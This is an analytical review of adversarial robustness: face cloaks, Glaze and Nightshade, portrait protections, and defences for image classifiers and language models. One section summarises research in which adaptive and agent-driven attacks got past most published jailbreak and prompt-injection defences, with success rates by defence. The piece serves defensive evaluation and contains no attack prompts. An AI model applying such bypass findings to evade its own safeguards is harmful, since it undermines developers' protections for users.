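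An agent receives the code of a defence and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures within the permitted limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. In March 2025, the best agent on the 51 real-world defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of them. An agent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only about 13% of the real-world defences.

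The agents often failed because of old or untidy software. The best agent got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22 of them. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. These failures are weak evidence that the defences are robust.

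Results improved quickly. In the version published in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defences, and that all their agents together broke 37% of these and 87% of the exercises. Those models are now more than a year old, so current agents would probably score higher. Even in 2025, an agent could do some entire evaluations without help, for about $0.50 to $4 per defence in the March tests. Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated still holds for a tool with fixed settings, but an agent can read the code and adjust its attack.

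### Safeguards for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, two kinds of attack on language models. In a *jailbreak*, the user gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's wishes. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

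They argue that the field had forgotten what research on images had taught. Most designers tested their defences on a fixed list of old attacks or used general attack software without adapting it. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted several automated methods to each defence and gave them plenty of computing power. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded:

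| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case |
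| | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks had rarely succeeded against some of these defences, with success rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Keeping MELON's check secret did not help much, because attackers who did not know how it worked still succeeded 76% of the time.

The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different tasks. They examined whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort this would take, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. But the human figure counts a case as a success if any participant managed it, so it does not show what a typical attacker could do.

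AI agents have also begun to improve attacks. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants raised attack success against three recent defences by up to 50–60%. In *Claudini* (2026), agents built mostly on earlier ideas to develop attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

Later work partly confirms these poor results. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection. Five of them stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but adaptive attacks got past four of the five. The exception, Progent, is a *system-level* defence. Such defences restrict what an agent can do, so they depend less on the model recognising a malicious instruction. *AutoDojo* finds that several of them give some protection against adaptive attacks. This is compatible with the results of Nasr and colleagues, because the twelve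 defences they tested mostly tried to make the model or a filter resist the attack.

Testing has improved unevenly since then. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations of agent security still used a fixed attack. Most also did not report how often the defence blocked legitimate actions. A defence that stops 95% of attacks is of little practical use if it also blocks 40% of normal work.

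*RATION* (2026) presents a system-level defence that controls an agent's access according to risk, and tests it with adaptive attacks, with up to 200 attempts per task. Some of them succeeded. One attack that the team wrote by hand specifically for RATION did worse than the benchmark's ordinary fixed attack, so an attack designed with knowledge of a defence is not necessarily a strong test of it. The team optimised its attacks only against RATION and acknowledges that the rival defences in its comparison may be more vulnerable than their scores suggest. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) avoids this problem by refining its attacks separately for each defence, but it allows only ten rounds of refinement.

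## What failed cloaks imply for adversarial defences

When a recogniser identifies someone in a cloaked photo, the person's protection has failed and the model has withstood an attack. This could suggest that protections never last or that AI models have become hard to fool, depending on what kind of attack the model withstood. The user computed the cloak without access to the tracker's recogniser and could not revise it afterwards, whereas the researchers who broke most published model defences had access to the finished model and could keep trying until something worked.

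### Fixed and freshly chosen perturbations

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that only two cloaks and two recognisers exist, with these results:

| | Recogniser 1 | Recogniser 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloak A | Identifies Alice | Fails |
| Cloak B | Fails | Identifies Alice |

Suppose recogniser 1 identifies Alice through cloak A but not cloak B, and recogniser 2 does the reverse. With the same cloaks and recognisers, whoever chooses second wins. If Alice posts a cloaked photo, the tracker can then use the recogniser that identifies her. But if a station has to install one recogniser and Alice finds out which, she can wear the pattern that defeats it.

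In symbols, the failure of every cloak would establish

∀δ ∃f: for every perturbation δ, there is some model f that withstands it.

A robust model has to meet a stricter condition:

∃f ∀δ: there is a single model f that withstands every permitted perturbation δ.

In the example, the first statement is true and the second is false. Cloaks can therefore fail even if every model is easy to fool.

The adapted CLIP is a real case of this, since it defeated LowKey but remained vulnerable to new adversarial examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues even expected that a cloak designed against it could also fool every other recogniser they had tested. LowKey had computed its patterns on quite different networks, and withstanding those is much easier for CLIP than withstanding patterns computed on CLIP itself.

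Purification also works better when the other side can't adapt to it. It can remove a cloak that a user has already posted, because the user can't adjust the cloak in response. But PixelDefend, a purification defence, lost most of its apparent robustness when attackers took the purifier into account.

### Stating the rules of the game

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that papers on defences against adversarial examples mostly studied abstract games that matched no specific security problem. They wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal and knowledge, and which changes to the input are possible. The rules of such a game also include the order of moves and whether either side gets another turn. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for writing out their own games.

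Gilmer and colleagues object in particular to the usual requirement that the attacker's change be too small to notice. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and gains little from an invisible pattern. Cloaks fit the requirement better than most attacks, because users want their photos to look normal. But cloaks don't fit the usual order of moves, in which the person who computes the perturbation goes last.

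The rules differ between four settings in which people use or resist adversarial changes:

| Setting | Who commits first? | Who can test against the other? | Does a failure expose the past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face cloak | The user, when posting a photo | The tracker can run the cloaking tool. The user usually can't query the tracker's recogniser. | Yes. Saved photos become usable for identifying the user. |
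| Cloak against an image generator | The artist or the person pictured, when posting | The forger can run the tool and look at the generator's output. The artist can test public generators, but not the forger's set-up. | Yes. The forger can use pictures saved years earlier. |
| Model released with fixed weights | The developer, on release | The attacker can inspect the model and test attacks in private. The developer may never see them. | Yes, in the sense that every copy already downloaded keeps the weakness. |
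| Hosted model that its provider can update | The provider, with each version | The attacker can send requests, which the provider can monitor and limit. | Partly. An update protects later requests, but can't undo harm already done. |

A developer who releases a model's weights is in much the same position as a cloak user, although the developer is defending a model and the cloak user is attacking one. Both give opponents a finished object to study for as long as they like. If someone finds a way around the model's safeguards, the developer can publish a better version, but people who want to misuse the model can keep the old one. A new version helps more when the weakness lets outsiders fool a system they don't run, such as a camera at a station, because the operator has a reason to install it.

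The provider of a hosted model can update it in response to attacks. The attacker can still adapt to each version, so any single version has the same problem as a released model, but a successful attack may stop working the next day. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say cloak users can't have this kind of arms race.

### A check from image generators

The argument about who moves last should also apply to cloaks against image generators. People can *fine-tune* a generator (train it a little further) on a few pictures so that it imitates an artist's style or produces new images of a particular person. Glaze and similar tools try to disrupt this by altering pictures before they are posted. As with face cloaks, the person posting commits to an alteration before the forger chooses a method.

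A forger needs the brushwork and texture to survive, while a tracker needs only enough detail to tell one face from another, so the forger's task is harder in that respect. But the forger can see at once whether an imitation looks right, whereas a tracker with only cloaked photos of Alice can't directly check whether it would recognise her.

#### Glaze

Hönig and colleagues tested three protection tools, Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned a public generator on 18 protected pictures per artist, using four methods to weaken the protection. Online workers then compared the results with imitations based on unprotected art. If workers preferred the imitations based on protected art 50% of the time, the protection had made no difference. With the most effective method, the median preference rate across artists was above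 40% for every tool.

Glaze sometimes failed even when nobody tried to remove it. Workers preferred 30% of the imitations made from glazed art without a countermeasure, whereas Hönig and colleagues calculate that the Glaze team's tests implied at most 10%. They attribute the gap to small differences in how the two groups fine-tuned the generator. This sensitivity is a serious weakness because artists can't control a forger's settings.

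The judges were not artists. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit some, but most were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' limitations. Protection also varied a lot among the ten artists, who had no way to check with the tools how well they were protected.

Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), from the Glaze team, had already tested an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, using its designers' code. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* reports several limitations, including that the method had little effect for artists whose work the generator did not already know well. Hönig and colleagues checked whether their own best method had the same limitation and found almost the same success rate for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

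In reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team confirmed that their method significantly weakened Glaze version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. The team objected that cleaning a picture also removes details of the artist's style, especially in faces, textured art and high-contrast work. This objection weakened somewhat when the team received the original code and acknowledged that it produced better pictures than the team's own reconstruction had.

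The team also released version 2.1, with changes aimed at this method. Hönig and colleagues accept that it protects newly glazed pictures against the specific attacks they described. The Glaze project page still says that compressing a picture or adding noise to it does not break the protection, but adding noise significantly weakened it in the tests on version 1.1.1.

#### Nightshade

Nightshade, from the same Chicago group, is meant to damage the generator itself. An artist alters pictures so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word, and might draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, argue that this can work because even a training set of billions of pictures contains relatively few for any one concept. In the University of Chicago's *Fighting back against AI piracy*, Ben Zhao said the aim was to give "a little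 bit of teeth to copyright".

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used image-protection tools to produce altered pictures and trained a model to recognise and remove the changes. The model detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms in their test. They report that it also worked on Glaze, and that a single model could recognise the output of several tools.

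If a company detects and discards every picture that Nightshade has altered, it no longer trains on that artist's work, which is what many artists want. Removing the alterations is worse for artists, because the company can then use the pictures. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, quotes her as warning that artists who use such tools still risk having their work used for training without their consent.

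#### Portraits

Tests of portrait protections in 2025 and 2026 gave similar results. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined four tools meant to stop a generator from learning a person's face. None still worked after the images were cleaned, whether with ordinary smoothing filters or with generative models. The test favoured the tools, because they could compute their changes to the images on the same generator that the forger would use.

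Some protections weaken even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, compressed 100 protected portraits and halved their size, much as a website or phone might. They compared edits of these pictures with edits of the unprotected originals, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. All eight protections lost some of their effect. For DF-RAP, a tool designed to survive compression by social networks, the similarity rose from 0.51 to 0.88, so the editing software worked almost normally again. For FaceLock, it rose only from 0.52 to 0.60.

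Forgers may not need a specialised removal tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general image-editing models with a simple text instruction to remove protections. Across eight case studies of six protections, this worked better than existing specialised attacks. Keeping a protection tool's code secret, as the Glaze team does, is little help against this method because it does not depend on knowing the tool.

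*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* reports the most informative positive result, for a protection called PDM. PDM's training included compression, resizing and noise. The paper measures how well a fine-tuned generator could reproduce a person. The score is the share of generated images with a detectable face, multiplied by the similarity of those faces to the real one, so a lower score means better protection. PhotoGuard, in the third column, had the best score of the nine earlier tools in the paper's main comparison on faces.

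| What the forger did | No protection | PhotoGuard | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the pictures as posted | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Compressed them first | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Regenerated them with an image model | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned a generator of a different design | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

Compression removed nearly all of PhotoGuard's protection but only a little of PDM's, which was trained with simulated processing. Without that simulation, PDM's score after compression was 0.21 instead of 0.12 (lower means stronger protection). The training helped only against the kind of processing it simulated, and regenerating the pictures still removed PDM's protection completely. PDM's designers suggest adding regeneration to its training, but they don't know whether that would work.

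These results agree with the argument from the order of moves, but many of them don't depend on it. Hönig and colleagues point out that their best methods used only techniques that existed before the protections came out, so those protections would fail even if forgers never learned anything new. The order of moves matters most for a tool that passed a demanding test when it was released, and few of the tools tested so far have done so.

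### Do fixed protections decay?

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect decay. Let P(δ, f) be the protection that a cloak δ gives against a recogniser f, and let Fₜ be the set of recognisers that exist at time t. A tracker who can choose any of them leaves the user with

protection at time t = minimum of P(δ, f) over all f in Fₜ.

New recognisers join the set and old ones stay in it, so the minimum protection can only fall or stay the same. If a cloak gives 95% protection against one recogniser and 90% against another, the minimum is 90%. Adding a third recogniser, against which the cloak gives 97%, doesn't raise the minimum because the tracker can still use the second. If a fourth lowers it to 40%, protection for that photo can't rise above 40% again.

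The formula gives the direction of change but not its speed, so a cloak could keep its 90% for decades. The best evidence of an actual decline is the five-year test on ImageNet, but LowKey still worked on the newer MagFace. PDM kept nearly all its protection on a slightly later generator in the same family as its surrogate, and lost much of it on the generator with a different design. As in the face tests, a model's similarity to the surrogate seems to matter more than its date.

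Some fixed protections don't weaken over time. A randomised-smoothing certificate is a theorem about a particular model and picture, so no future attack within its radius can invalidate it. Nobody can retrain a recogniser to use information that a camera never recorded, either. Face cloaks have neither advantage, because they leave the person recognisable and rely on weaknesses that future models may not have.

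The evidence therefore supports this conclusion for cloaks and other unproven protections that nobody can update. It doesn't support a general rate of decay or a rule that a protection fails within a year.

### Testing against opponents who respond

The case for adaptive tests is the strongest of the four. Fawkes and Chameleon both held up fairly well against general-purpose processing, but lost most or all of their protection against networks trained on their output. The same happened repeatedly to defences for image classifiers and, more recently, to safeguards for language models. These technologies have different attackers and defenders, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to face recognition.

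One objection is that passing an adaptive test proves little, because the result depends on the skill of whoever designs the attack, and designers have little incentive to break their own tool. Such a test can expose a bad protection much more reliably than it can confirm a good one. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list 34 protections against image generators, 18 of which have faced some countermeasure intended to remove them. They warn that the table records only whether somebody ran such a test, not whether the protection held.

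A second objection is that a user may never face the most capable opponent. The actual opponent could be a stalker with an old, free recogniser. This is a reason to report results for several opponents, including the most capable one. Zhang and colleagues separate tests with no processing, tests with routine processing such as compression, and tests with countermeasures aimed at the protection. They say that success against uninformed opponents is little evidence of success against informed ones.

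The test also has to give the final chance to adapt to whichever side will have it in practice. For a cloak, researchers should leave the altered photos unchanged and let the tracker train on the cloaking tool's output. For a released model, they should keep the weights unchanged and let the attacker optimise against them. A hosted model needs a longer test in which the provider can also respond. Researchers could then measure how long an attack keeps working after it first succeeds and how much harm it does before the provider stops it.

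Pleimling and colleagues recommend that designers test every future image protection against general image models. This would be a useful minimum test, much as AutoAttack is for classifiers.

### Are models now robust?

The failure of image cloaks does not show that adversarial defences are easy to build in general. Someone running a face recognition system can resist cloaks without losing accuracy on ordinary photos, whereas adversarial training usually reduces a model's accuracy and still leaves it making many errors under attack.

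The difference arises because the tracker's recogniser has an easier task. It only has to cope with perturbations that are already fixed, while a model that faces live attackers has to resist any new ones they devise.

Newer models may resist old perturbations partly because they have become more robust in general. Researchers could test this by computing a fresh perturbation against each generation of recognisers and measuring how large it has to be to work. If the required change grew steadily until people could easily see it, that would be good evidence of progress. The failure of an old cloak is not such evidence, because a recogniser can resist the old pattern and still fail on a new one of the same size.

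Model developers can take some narrower reassurance from the failure of cloaks. Like a cloak user, an attacker who plants altered images in public data has to choose the alterations before the developer trains on the images. The developer can look for the output of known tools, as LightShed does, and remove it. A provider that keeps records of requests can also search them later with a better detector and find attacks it missed at the time, since the attacker cannot change a request already sent. But the developer has to find altered data before it does damage, and a detector trained on known tools may miss a new one.

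The evidence shows that models can learn to resist particular fixed perturbations, but not that they are robust to attackers who can choose new ones.

### Must every defence fail?

Cloaks have failed to protect people from face recognition, and dozens of defences have failed to protect models from adversarial attacks. If the side that commits first loses, building any defence that an opponent can study might seem pointless.

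But cloaks are awkward evidence for a claim about model defences, because a cloak fails when a model's defence succeeds. The records of cloaks and model defences both show an advantage for the side that moves last, but that side can win only if the other has no option that works against every reply. If the earlier example had a third recogniser that identified Alice under both cloaks, the station could install it first and she would lose whichever cloak she chose.

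Randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness to small enough changes to a picture. Adversarial training offers no guarantee, but it provides some measured robustness that has survived years of attacks. Defences that restrict what an AI agent can do avoid part of the problem, because an attacker who fools the model still can't make the agent do what the system forbids. None of these gives complete protection, but they show that not every defence must fail.

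The conclusion also treats any successful attack as total failure. This is close to the truth for a cloak, because one readable photo may be enough to identify Alice for years. It is less true of a hosted model whose provider filters requests. A filter that stops 95% of attacks is valuable if each successful attack does limited harm, particularly if the provider can repair the filter. It is much less reassuring if a single success does irreversible harm, such as the theft of a database.
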